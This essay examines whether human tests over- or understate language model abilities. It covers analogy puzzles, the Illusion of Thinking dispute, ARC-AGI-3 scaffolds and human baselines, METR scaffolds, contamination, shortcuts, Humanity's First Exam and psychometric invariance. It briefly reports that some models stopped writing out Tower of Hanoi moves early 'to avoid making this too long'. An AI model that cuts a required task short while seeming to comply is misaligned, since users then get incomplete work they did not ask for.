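Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, tested their claim that counting was the obstacle by letting GPT-4 write and run code. GPT-4 used the code to look up each letter's position, without any hint to do so. Its scores matched those of about 200 people, although it did significantly worse than they did without code.

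But the two versions of GPT-4 also received different instructions. The version without code was told to give only the answer, while the version with code was free to write out its reasoning and usually did. The improvement could have come from the code, the written reasoning, or both.

Lewis and Mitchell's results give two further reasons to doubt that counting was the only obstacle. The models were generally accurate when asked for the letter just before or after a given one in the shuffled alphabets. Lewis and Mitchell also used a puzzle in which one digit is missing from a grid. When they moved the gap from its usual place in the bottom right corner, people did as well as before but the models' scores fell sharply, even though this puzzle has no alphabet to count through.

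A better experiment would print each letter's position beside it (x1 y2 l3 k4) and still ask for an immediate answer. This would remove the counting without adding code or written reasoning. If GPT-4's score rose to the human level, counting was the obstacle, but if it stayed low, the model was missing something closer to analogy itself. The researchers could also ask which letter comes two places after "t", which requires counting but no analogy, and see whether the model fails about as often as it does on the puzzles. The evidence so far shows that GPT-4 could solve these puzzles with code and room to write, but not which of the two it needed.

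### Why written reasoning helps

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each new token, it passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer does many calculations in parallel but needs the previous layer's results first. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps can build on one another for each token, and this limit is the same for easy and hard questions.

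Writing lifts this limit because each token the model writes becomes part of its input. A model with *L* layers has about *L* steps in sequence for an immediate answer. If it first writes *T* tokens of working, it has up to

*L* × (*T* + 1)

steps. With 80 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is 80,080 steps instead of 80.

For example, suppose somebody hides a ball under one of five cups and reads out a long list of swaps. To answer at once, a model must combine all the swaps in one pass through its layers. It can save steps by combining some of them in parallel, but it will fail if the list is long enough. If it can write down where the ball is after each swap, it only has to work out one swap at a time. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal showing that models of the usual design cannot solve many sequential problems in a single pass, and that each extra token they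 write can extend what they compute.

A test that requires an immediate answer is therefore like a maths exam without paper for working. Since late 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models" to write out their working at length before they answer, and testers can often set how much they write (the thinking budget). A 2025 study by Muennighoff and colleagues found that larger budgets raised scores on hard maths and science questions.

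More thinking doesn't help on every task. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) compared thinking and non-thinking versions of models, giving both the same total number of tokens, which the non-thinking versions could spend on repeated attempts. The two did about equally well on an established set of maths problems, but the thinking versions did better on recent competition problems. On easy puzzles, the non-thinking versions did as well or better, and the thinking versions often found the right answer early but went on to explore wrong ones.

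### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The same Apple study caused an argument in June 2025 over its results on hard puzzles. The researchers chose four puzzles that they could make harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In another, River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

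The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the list. Every model's accuracy fell to about zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point the models also began to think less, although they had plenty of their thinking budget left. Giving them a method for solving the puzzle made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be running into fundamental barriers to reasoning.

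Lawsen (2025) attributed the models' failures to the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, yet the study had marked models as wrong for not solving it. Each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens to write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for about 12 disks. Some models stopped early and wrote that they did so "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, several models were highly accurate, though the number of trials was small.

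Shojaee and colleagues then revised their paper, removing the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But most of the failures had occurred on smaller puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. In Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first mistake typically came at about the 40th of 255 moves, long before a model could run out of space.

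Another possible explanation is that small random slips add up. Lawsen points out that a model that gets each token right 99.99% of the time will produce 10,000 tokens without an error only 37% of the time. A constant rate of slips doesn't fit the results, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. If "nearly perfect" means 97%, the same rate of slips per move would give

0.97^(255/31) ≈ 0.78,

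or 78%, with eight disks. In fact, almost none of the solutions it tried in its reasoning at that size were correct. It must have made more errors per move as the number of disks grew. Shojaee and colleagues also removed the randomness from the way DeepSeek-R1 picks its tokens, and it still collapsed at eight disks.

Lawsen's program test doesn't show that the models could have done the original task. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model can recall a program for it without being able to carry out the moves. Shojaee and colleagues compare answering with a program to wanting to use software in an exam that tests integration by hand.

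The evidence still shows that the thinking models of early 2025 could not reliably write out long procedures, even when they had the method, and that they failed some short puzzles. This is a weaker finding than a fundamental barrier. The drop in effort may also depend on the set-up. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), models worked on the puzzles together in a dialogue and kept using tokens even when a puzzle was unsolvable. The results also don't show that people are better at this task, because Shojaee and colleagues compared models only with one another. Few people could write out 255 moves without a mistake if they had no disks to look at.

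### Letters, tokens and grids

The way a question reaches a model can also put it at a disadvantage. People see the letters in a word, but a model receives each token as an entry from a fixed list. If the software splits "strawberry" into the tokens "straw" and "berry", the model can count the r's only if it has learned how each token is spelled. A tester can check whether this is the problem by writing "s t r a w b e r r y", which normally gives each letter its own token. The puzzles with shuffled alphabets already had spaces between the letters, so word splitting probably doesn't explain those failures.

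In ARC puzzles, a person sees coloured squares, but testers usually give a language model rows of digits, with one digit for each colour. A grid of 30 by 30 squares becomes 900 digits, and two squares that touch vertically end up 30 digits apart. The model has to reconstruct a shape that a person sees at a glance. Giving the model a picture instead avoids this but introduces errors in visual perception.

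Training on similar puzzles can make the digits less of an obstacle. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched digits to ARC's colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The model had therefore probably seen many such puzzles in training.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third version of the benchmark replaces the still grids with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and can press a few keys or click on a square, but has to discover both the rules and the goal. To score each level, the tester divides the human baseline number of actions by the player's number and squares the result. A model that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 therefore scores 1%.

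When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. It had no tools and received the same short prompt as every other model. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly, to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

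The launch paper argues that the interface was not what held the models back. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% when researchers gave it a scaffold built for this kind of game. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the scaffold. The first result shows that a model could read the grid and play through the interface, but the interface could still have lowered scores in other games.

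Later results show how large that loss can be. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores in two scaffolds. In the standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models, Astra kept only the notes it selected from one move to the next. The other scaffold used OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long conversations.

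| Thinking effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With notes only, raising the effort from low to maximum added 45 points. When the scaffold preserved the model's reasoning, effort hardly mattered, because even the lowest score was close to the ceiling. A thinking budget may therefore seem important mainly because a model has to keep redoing its earlier reasoning. With notes only, the whole test cost about $50,000 with no thinking but $26,000 at maximum effort. The notes-only gains also shrink at higher effort levels, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes as typical.

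The human testers received the same short prompt and list of available actions as the models, and had one attempt at each game. They also remembered what they had tried and why. Preserving the model's reasoning is closer to their situation than making it rely on notes, although the match isn't exact because written reasoning also serves as a scratch pad, which the human testers didn't have. In a further trial, Astra could also write and run code, and it built maze solvers and other tools for particular games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no similar tools.

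### What a human score of 100% means

The ARC Prize Foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each game, usually out of about ten who tried it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. People finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Only two of the 14 people who tried bp35 finished it, while all ten who tried r11l did.

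The baseline for the number of actions is also selective, because it is the median among only those players who completed the level. A model that scores 100% has therefore matched a typical successful player on every game, although each tester tried only about nine games. The blogger momom2 objects in *momom2's shortform* that the scoring guarantees a high human score and penalizes anything below it. Squaring does make the penalty steep, since a player who needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%.

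These choices make "humans 100%, AI below 1%" a poor summary of the difference between an average person and the models of early 2026. They account for only part of that difference, because a player who finished 42% of the games at the baseline speed would still have scored far above 1%. Astra has since passed even the selective standard, using fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels when run at maximum effort with its reasoning preserved.

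A fair human baseline should state who took the test, how much practice they had, and what share of all attempts succeeded. It should also distinguish the average person from the best person and from a panel in which somebody succeeds. Any of the three can be a useful comparison, but a model's score has to be calculated the same way. For instance, if people get credit when two out of ten succeed, a model should get ten attempts too.

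### When a better scaffold makes no difference

Better scaffolds don't always raise scores. METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, measures a model's "50% time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the time a human expert needs for tasks at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR uses fairly simple, general scaffolds, and some people suspected that these understated what models could do.

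METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026) compared how models perform on software tasks in METR's own scaffolds and in Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. One of METR's scaffolds, ReAct, lets the model act, see the result and act again. In the other, Triframe, copies of the model propose several actions and rate them, and the scaffold carries out the highest-rated one.

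To check whether the differences could be due to chance, METR repeatedly drew random samples from the results and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result.

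The commercial products may have lost some of their advantage because they are designed for a user who checks in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although no user was present to reply. METR also notes that its versions of the two products were rough, and that a special version of GPT-5 for Codex might have done better. The choice of scaffold probably mattered much more on ARC-AGI-3 because one of the two scaffolds there withheld the model's own earlier reasoning, whereas all four scaffolds here let the model use tools and see the results of its earlier actions.

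### How much help is fair?

If testers can keep adding examples, time and tools until a model passes, no failure will ever count against it. In an extreme case, the ARC Prize Foundation built a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying people's moves. Its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also lists an agent that reached 100% on those games, whose rules the agent's builders could have studied beforehand. The foundation keeps such results off its official leaderboard because they may reflect the intelligence of the people who built the system.

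A reasonable rule is that help is fair if a test-taker who lacks the ability would still fail with it. The replay program breaks this rule because any model would pass with it. In less obvious cases, testers can settle on the help in advance and then use it on new problems that its designers have not seen. They can also give it to a much weaker model. If that model's score rises to the same level, the scores probably come from the help rather than the models' ability.

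Preserving Astra's reasoning passes this test fairly easily, because it adds no information about the games and OpenAI designed it for general use. The scaffold that took Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another looks more like a strategy for certain games. For the Tower of Hanoi, the answer depends on which ability the tester wants to measure. Asking for a program fairly tests whether a model knows the method, but a model could write one without being able to carry out the moves.

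A comparison with people also requires that both sides get equivalent help. Lampinen's examples meet this condition because the people had practised too. The maze solvers Astra wrote do not, but they are good evidence of what the model can do with a computer. Someone deciding whether to use Astra for real work would also want to know its score with them, since they would almost certainly let it use a computer.

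## When do human tests make models look better than they are?

Awkward wording, missing tools and a lack of room for working can all lower a model's score, but a model can also pass a test without the ability the test was meant to measure. It may have seen the answers before, picked up an unintended clue, or recalled many similar questions. People do these things too, but a language model has read more past exam papers than any student has.

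### Leaked questions

Contamination needs no bad faith. People post exam questions and worked solutions online, and developers collect web pages by the billion for training. Suppose that a model can solve a share *a* of a test's questions, that a share *c* of the questions has leaked, and that the model remembers the answer to a leaked question with probability *m*. Memory helps only on the questions it could not have solved anyway, so

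score = *a* + *c* × *m* × (1 − *a*).

If half the test has leaked and a model remembers half of the leaked answers, a model that would otherwise score 60% scores 70%, but one that would otherwise score 95% scores only 96%. Leaks therefore help weak models most and make the differences between models look smaller.

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for the questions, but outsiders can rarely do this. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024), in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, pointed out that OpenAI had released no information about the training data of its most advanced models. Testers can instead give a model the first half of a question and see whether it completes the rest word for word, or compare its scores on questions published before and after its training ended. The most convincing check is to test the model on newly written questions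 of the same kind and difficulty.

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Scores tended to fall more for models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text, as one would expect if they had seen it in training. The leading models of the time scored only slightly lower, perhaps because they could solve nearly all the problems without remembering them.

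In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and a colleague tested directly for memory of SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real bug reports in public software projects. They gave models only the text of a report and asked which file contained the bug. Accuracy reached 76% for projects in SWE-bench but at most 53% for other projects. Because models can often guess the file from the report, as the 53% shows, only the 23-point difference suggests memory. Even that difference could come from models knowing popular projects well, without having seen the fixes.

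### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature of the test that happens to correlate with the right answer. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell describes Clever Hans, a German horse who tapped out answers to arithmetic problems. An official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine because he could answer even when his trainer was away. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had learned to stop tapping when the questioner's expression changed.

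Machines find shortcuts in the same way. Mitchell's 2024 essay describes an image classifier that seemed to recognise skin cancer but relied partly on whether the photograph contained a ruler, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. To detect a shortcut, researchers can remove the clue or break its link with the answer, for example by adding rulers to the photographs of harmless growths, and then test again. In multiple-choice tests, the options themselves can be the clue.

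This only works if the researchers already suspect a particular clue. Mitchell's group used a more general method. They gave people and three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, puzzles from ConceptARC and asked them to produce each output grid and state the rule behind it. ConceptARC is a simpler relative of ARC in which each puzzle depends on one basic concept, such as inside and outside. When their grids were right, the models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, and people about 90%.

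If a model and a person both got 80% of the grids right, the model would have solved about 56% of the puzzles in the intended way and the person 72%. For the model's other correct grids, its rule either did not fit the examples or fitted them using a feature that was not meant to matter. On one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, o3's rule ignored orientation and misdescribed the examples, but produced the right grid by chance.

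The models' rules almost always matched the grids they had produced, whether the grids were right or wrong. This makes it more likely that the rules reflect how the models reached their answers, though a model could still invent its explanation afterwards. An unintended rule may not always be a mistake. The models received digits instead of colours, and one of Gemini's rules depended on the numerical properties of those digits. A person looking at coloured squares could not arrive at such a rule, so the encoding may account for part of the difference between 70% and 90%.

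The same models did badly when given the puzzles as pictures. Sometimes they gave the intended rule but failed to apply it, for example because they got the grid size wrong. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' grasp of some puzzles and understated their grasp of others.

### Broad recall

Even if a test question isn't in a model's training data, thousands of similar ones may be. The model can then put together an answer from those questions and their answers, without the more general ability the test is meant to measure. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls this "approximate retrieval". It's the hardest of the three problems to define, because experts also legitimately rely on recognising familiar cases, as a doctor does when diagnosing measles at a glance.

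Researchers look for broad recall by altering a familiar question so that the usual answer no longer works. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi and colleagues (2025) took 68 multiple-choice questions like those in medical licensing exams and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. All six models tested did worse. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lost about 9 points, while Llama 3.3 lost about 38.

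Some of that loss probably isn't due to recall, because choosing "None of the other answers" requires ruling out every alternative, which people may also find harder. A fair alteration should leave the question equally hard for someone who has the ability being tested, and the simplest way to check is to give both versions to people. Lewis and Mitchell did this with the shuffled alphabets, so their result is stronger evidence than a fall in the models' scores alone.

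*Embers of Autoregression*, another study that Mitchell cites, avoided the problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the answer. GPT-4 had to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded message was a likely sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, although decoding takes the same steps in both cases. A test that used only ordinary sentences would have made GPT-4 look much better at following those steps than it was.

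Recall can also produce wrong answers. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) mentions models that advise walking to a nearby car wash to get a car cleaned. Walking is the usual advice for a short trip, but here it leaves the car at home. Such failures were becoming harder to find by May 2026, and models had come close to the average human score on SimpleBench, a collection of similar questions, in about a year and a half. The Epoch AI author also suspects that these failures matter little in longer tasks, where a model can notice its mistake. Broad recall is therefore a weaker explanation for the scores of 2026 models than it was for GPT-4's, at least on written questions.

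### Mitchell's position and a reply

Mitchell concludes from cases like these that beating people on a benchmark named "reading comprehension" does not show that a model reads better than they do. Mitchell also objects that researchers usually report only accuracy, and seldom check how a model reaches its answers or whether it gives the same answer when asked again, copes with changes that would not trouble a person, and succeeds on other tests of the same ability.

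Mitchell wants researchers to study models the way psychologists study infants, and gives an example. In 2007, a team showed babies a puppet struggling up a hill. One puppet helped it up and another pushed it down. The babies nearly always reached for the helper, and the team concluded that the babies preferred kind behaviour. In 2012, a second team noticed that the climber bounced at the top only in the helping scenes. When it bounced in both scenes, babies chose each puppet about equally often. The original team's lead author replied in 2015 with experiments suggesting that the second team's changes to the scenes had hidden the climber's goal. In 2024, a study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for either puppet.

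This is a demanding standard, and 17 years is far longer than any language model stays in use. But the important step, the comparison with and without bouncing, was one simple experiment. Mitchell also thinks that tests can understate ability, and gives the puzzles presented as pictures as an example. Mitchell asks for more careful methods instead of harder benchmarks.

Critics of this position reply that a model may have a general ability even if it solves problems in a way no person would. Millière and Rathkopf regard it as a bias to dismiss a successful strategy just because it differs from the human one. For example, ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 into compact sets of logical rules and developed its own shorthand for them. Few people would play that way, yet Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on nearly every level. A shortcut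 that worked only on familiar items would not have produced that result.

Both sides agree that the most important test is whether success carries over to new problems. Clever Hans's method failed as soon as Pfungst changed the conditions, while Astra's worked on games whose rules it had to discover. The two sides disagree about what an unfamiliar strategy means for cases nobody has tested. When a person solves ten problems, we have a fair idea which others they could solve, because we know roughly how people think. Mitchell argues that we can predict how a model's abilities will generalise only if we understand how its way of solving problems relates to ours. This is a good reason to be cautious about predictions from a score, but not to deny an ability that a model has shown on varied and new problems.

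### Why an exam predicts a person's work

Bar exam writers don't ask candidates to read a date off a letter or notice a missing page. Lawyers do such things every day, but nearly every candidate can do them, so these questions would take up time without separating good candidates from bad ones. The writers sensibly test what varies between candidates, which is knowledge of the law.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a piece of legal work succeeds only if the lawyer gets both the law and the ordinary things right, and that all human candidates get the ordinary things right 95% of the time. A candidate who gets the law right 60% of the time then succeeds in 0.60 × 0.95 = 57% of cases, and one who gets it right 90% of the time succeeds in about 86%. An exam that tests only the law therefore ranks these candidates correctly. A model that gets the law right 95% of the time but the ordinary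 things right only 50% of the time would come top in the exam and succeed in about 48% of cases, fewer than the candidate who gets the law right 60% of the time.

People also tend to acquire abilities together. Someone who passes the bar exam has usually spent years in classes, arguments and work placements, so passing is indirect evidence of skills the exam didn't test. A model may learn the law from text without any of that experience. According to an article from the University of Sydney (2026), a good score doesn't show that a model could advise a nervous client or use professional judgment when a situation is unclear. The article goes too far when it adds that, for AI, the exam measures only performance on the exam. Knowing the law is part of a lawyer's work, and a model with that knowledge can be useful to someone who has the other skills.

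The bar exam is also the best-known case of a misleading comparison between models and people. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model scored in about the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that this percentile appeared to come from results for the February sitting in Illinois, which includes many people who failed in July and who score well below the usual candidate.

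| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile overall | On the essays |
|---|---|---|
| February sitting | about 90th | – |
| July sitting | about 68th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

GPT-4's passing score was the same in every row, and only the people it was compared with changed. It did worst on the essays, which are probably closer to a lawyer's work than the multiple-choice questions are. The last row is the most relevant for comparing GPT-4 with practising lawyers.

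### Humanity's First Exam

If ordinary exams leave out what everybody can do, one remedy is to test those things separately. Google DeepMind published a benchmark of this kind, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al.), on 24 November 2026. It tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The name refers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions.

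The questions come in 136 families, each with one original (the seed) and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the researchers ran each question six times, without web search or code. They measured whether a model succeeded at least once and whether it succeeded every time.

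| Measure | What counts as a success |
|---|---|
| pass@1 | A single try at a prompt is right |
| pass@4 | At least one of four tries at a prompt is right |
| pass^4 | All four tries at a prompt are right |
| Family pass@4 | The model solves the family at least once |
| Family pass^4 | All 16 answers are right: four tries at each of the four prompts |

The difference between the two family measures is called the "Family Reliability Gap". The exam builds on a method by Yao and colleagues, which gets a figure for four tries out of six by averaging over all 15 possible choices of four. If a model answers a prompt correctly five times out of six, only five of the 15 choices avoid the wrong answer, so its pass^4 on that prompt is one third.

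The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try and solved every family at least once, but averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% right on one try and 92.4% of families perfect. Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7% of families perfect, and the weakest model got 18.6%. The reliability gap ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

Some fall is inevitable because even rare errors add up over many tries. If each try is independent, a model that is right 96% of the time has about an 85% chance (0.96⁴) of getting four in a row right. The top five's average is close to this figure only by coincidence, since a family requires 16 right answers, not four.

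| Right on one try | Four in a row, if independent | 16 in a row, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 90.8% | 68% | 21% |
| 96% | 85% | 52% |
| 97.8% | 91% | 70% |
| 98% | 92% | 72% |

Astra got 92.4% of the families perfect. If its errors were independent, that figure would have been about 70%, so they must be concentrated in a few families. If they all fell in the other 7.6%, Astra would be wrong on roughly 29% of its tries there. That looks more like a few specific weaknesses than a general tendency to make mistakes.

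Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can fail most tasks with many steps. At 97% accuracy per step, the chance of getting every step right does fall below half after 23 steps, if the errors are independent and the model never corrects one. If the errors are concentrated in certain kinds of steps, the model is much more likely to complete a long task without those steps than this calculation suggests, but it will repeatedly fail tasks that include them.

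The results also show how much a scoring rule can raise a score. Pass@4 counts the best of four tries, so someone who guesses at random among four options would score 68% (1 − 0.75⁴). Requiring perfect consistency lowers scores instead. Someone who makes one mistake in 100 questions would answer every question correctly in only 85% of the families.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

Humanity's First Exam consists of easy questions chosen because models sometimes fail them, so it isn't a random sample of easy questions. The researchers started from failures shared on social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds. In May and June 2026 they gave each candidate question, or "seed", four times to five models: two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. They kept a seed only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. It also had to have "shock value", meaning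 that a failure on it would look absurd in such a capable system.

The filter can change the average more than one might expect. Suppose all models behave alike on a pool of 1,000 questions, getting 900 of them right 99% of the time and the other 100 right 70% of the time. Their average is about 96%. For each easier question, the chance of at least one error in 20 tries is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, so the filter keeps about 164 of the 900. It also keeps practically all of the 100 harder ones. The models average only 88% on the questions that remain. People who get 95% of the whole pool right, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the models', still get 95%. The filter has turned the models' one-point lead over people into a seven-point deficit without any change in ability.

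The researchers also filtered the seeds by people's answers, but in the opposite direction. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters had answered each seed in the final set correctly. Both filters favour people, yet the raters averaged only 90.8% on a single attempt, below the top models' 96% to 98%. The raters' 90.8% isn't comparable with the models' 85.8%, which requires 16 right answers in a row. If the raters' errors were independent, they would get about 21% of the families perfect. Their errors are surely concentrated too, so the true figure would be higher.

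Selection can also distort comparisons between models. Four of the five models in the filter came from Google and Anthropic, so a question that only those companies' models got wrong had more chances of being included than one that only OpenAI's got wrong. This may have helped OpenAI's models take the top two places in the single-try results, but it can't fully explain the result, because the newer models differ from those in the filter and the researchers filtered only the seeds.

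The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam used a much harsher filter, rejecting any question that a leading model could answer at the time (University of Sydney, *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam*, 2026). The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors intended it to replace benchmarks on which models already scored above 90% (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). When the exam came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%.

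The score was that low partly because of how the questions were selected. Suppose that two equally able models can each answer half of a pool of questions, with chance deciding which half. If an exam keeps only the questions the first model gets wrong, that model scores 0% and the second scores 50%. Early scores on such an exam are therefore a poor measure of how far models are from experts, and some of the later improvement would occur even if new models were no better. The exam can still show whether a model knows the answers to these particular questions, which is useful as scores rise.

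### Errors in seeing

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects 23%. The 73% partly reflects the exam's content, since 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) include images. But on average, a prompt with an image still led to at least about twice as many wrong answers as a prompt with text alone.

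Extra thinking helped far less with these errors than with errors on text and symbols, probably because written reasoning helps when a problem has too many steps to do at once. A model that has misread a picture will reason carefully from the wrong description. A person would look again more closely. A model could use code to enlarge part of the image, but the exam did not allow it.

Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it tested models on a piece of IKEA furniture. Its staff laid out and labelled the parts, gave models the instruction manual, and asked in which step each part was first used. The best models scored about 40%. Informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour, though Epoch AI had no proper human baseline.

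Someone who wants a model to read signs or check parts against a manual should count all these errors, but a tester measuring reasoning should give the same problem in words where possible.

### Which way a test is likely to err

The way a test was built therefore gives a fair indication of the direction of its error.

| Feature of the test | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers are online | Raises scores, especially for weaker models |
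| Items contain accidental clues | Raises scores |
| Questions closely resemble many others | Raises scores |
| The best of several tries counts | Raises scores |
| Basic skills that all people share are left out | Makes a model look more ready for the job than it is |
| Authors kept questions that models had failed | Lowers scores, especially for the models used as a filter |
| Every try must be right | Lowers scores |
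| The answer depends on a picture | Lowers scores, and extra thinking helps little |
| The format is unfamiliar, or there is no room for working | Lowers scores |

An old professional exam in a standard format has most of the features that raise models' scores, while a new benchmark built from questions that are easy for people and hard for machines has most of the features that lower them. A benchmark that lowers scores when it is new can also come to raise them. At first its questions are new, and its authors may have chosen them because models got them wrong. A few years later the questions are online and developers have trained their models on similar ones, so the benchmark may overstate what a model can do.

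## Does a score on a human test mean the same thing for a model as for a person?

Anyone who says that a test raises or lowers a model's score assumes that there is a true value the score should match. For a maths exam, that value is fairly clearly the share of such problems the model can solve. It is much less clear for intelligence, personality or prejudice, because the same number might mean one thing for a person and something else, or nothing, for a model. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare such scores to the reading from a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

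### How psychologists build a test

The Big Five Inventory-2 is a personality questionnaire with 60 statements, such as "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". People rate their agreement from 1 to 5, and their answers give scores on five broad traits, including extraversion and open-mindedness.

To build such a test, psychologists start with a theory of how people differ and write items that should reflect each trait. They give the items to a sample of the people the test is for, in this case English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. They use factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. If the extraversion items form one group, that supports the theory. The psychologists replace items that fit badly, repeat the process, and check the final selection on answers they had held back. They use the test to score individuals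 only after these steps.

A simple model of how a trait affects the answer to item *i* is

X_i = α_i + λ_i·ξ + ε_i.

X_i is the score on the item, and ξ is the person's true level of the trait, which nobody can observe directly. The intercept α_i is the expected score when ξ is zero, which usually stands for the population average. The loading λ_i is how much the expected score rises with each unit of the trait. The term ε_i covers everything else that affects the answer, such as mood or careless reading.

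Psychologists estimate the intercepts and loadings from their sample, so the values describe that population and may be wrong for another. A test has measurement invariance if equal levels of the trait give the same distribution of answers in every group:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ),

where F is the distribution of answers and *g* is the group.

Three invented items show what can happen without it: "I start conversations with strangers", "I enjoy loud parties" and "I speak up in meetings". Suppose that for people each intercept is 3 and the loadings are 1, 0.8 and 0.6. Model A answers every item with mild agreement, so its intercepts are 3.4 and its loadings are zero. Model B has the human loadings, but its answers tend to deny having a social life, so its intercepts are 2.4. Without random error, they might score as follows.

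| | Strangers | Parties | Meetings | Total | True trait level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 3.50 | 3.40 | 3.30 | 10.2 | 0.5 |
| Model A | 3.40 | 3.40 | 3.40 | 10.2 | could be anything |
| Model B | 3.65 | 3.40 | 3.15 | 10.2 | 1.25 |

Human scoring would give all three a trait level of 0.5, which is right only for the person. Model A's total contains no information about extraversion. The problem is less serious for Model B because its loadings match the human ones, though its intercepts don't (psychologists call this metric invariance). Two models like B whose totals differ by 2.4 differ by one unit of the trait, just as two people would, so only comparisons between these models and people are invalid.

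### The argument against human tests

Sühr and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

1. A psychological or educational test is an instrument that its makers calibrated on a particular population, and not just a set of questions.
2. A score therefore measures the trait only in groups where the items relate to the trait in the same way.
3. Language models don't belong to the population, so researchers can't assume that the items work the same way for them.
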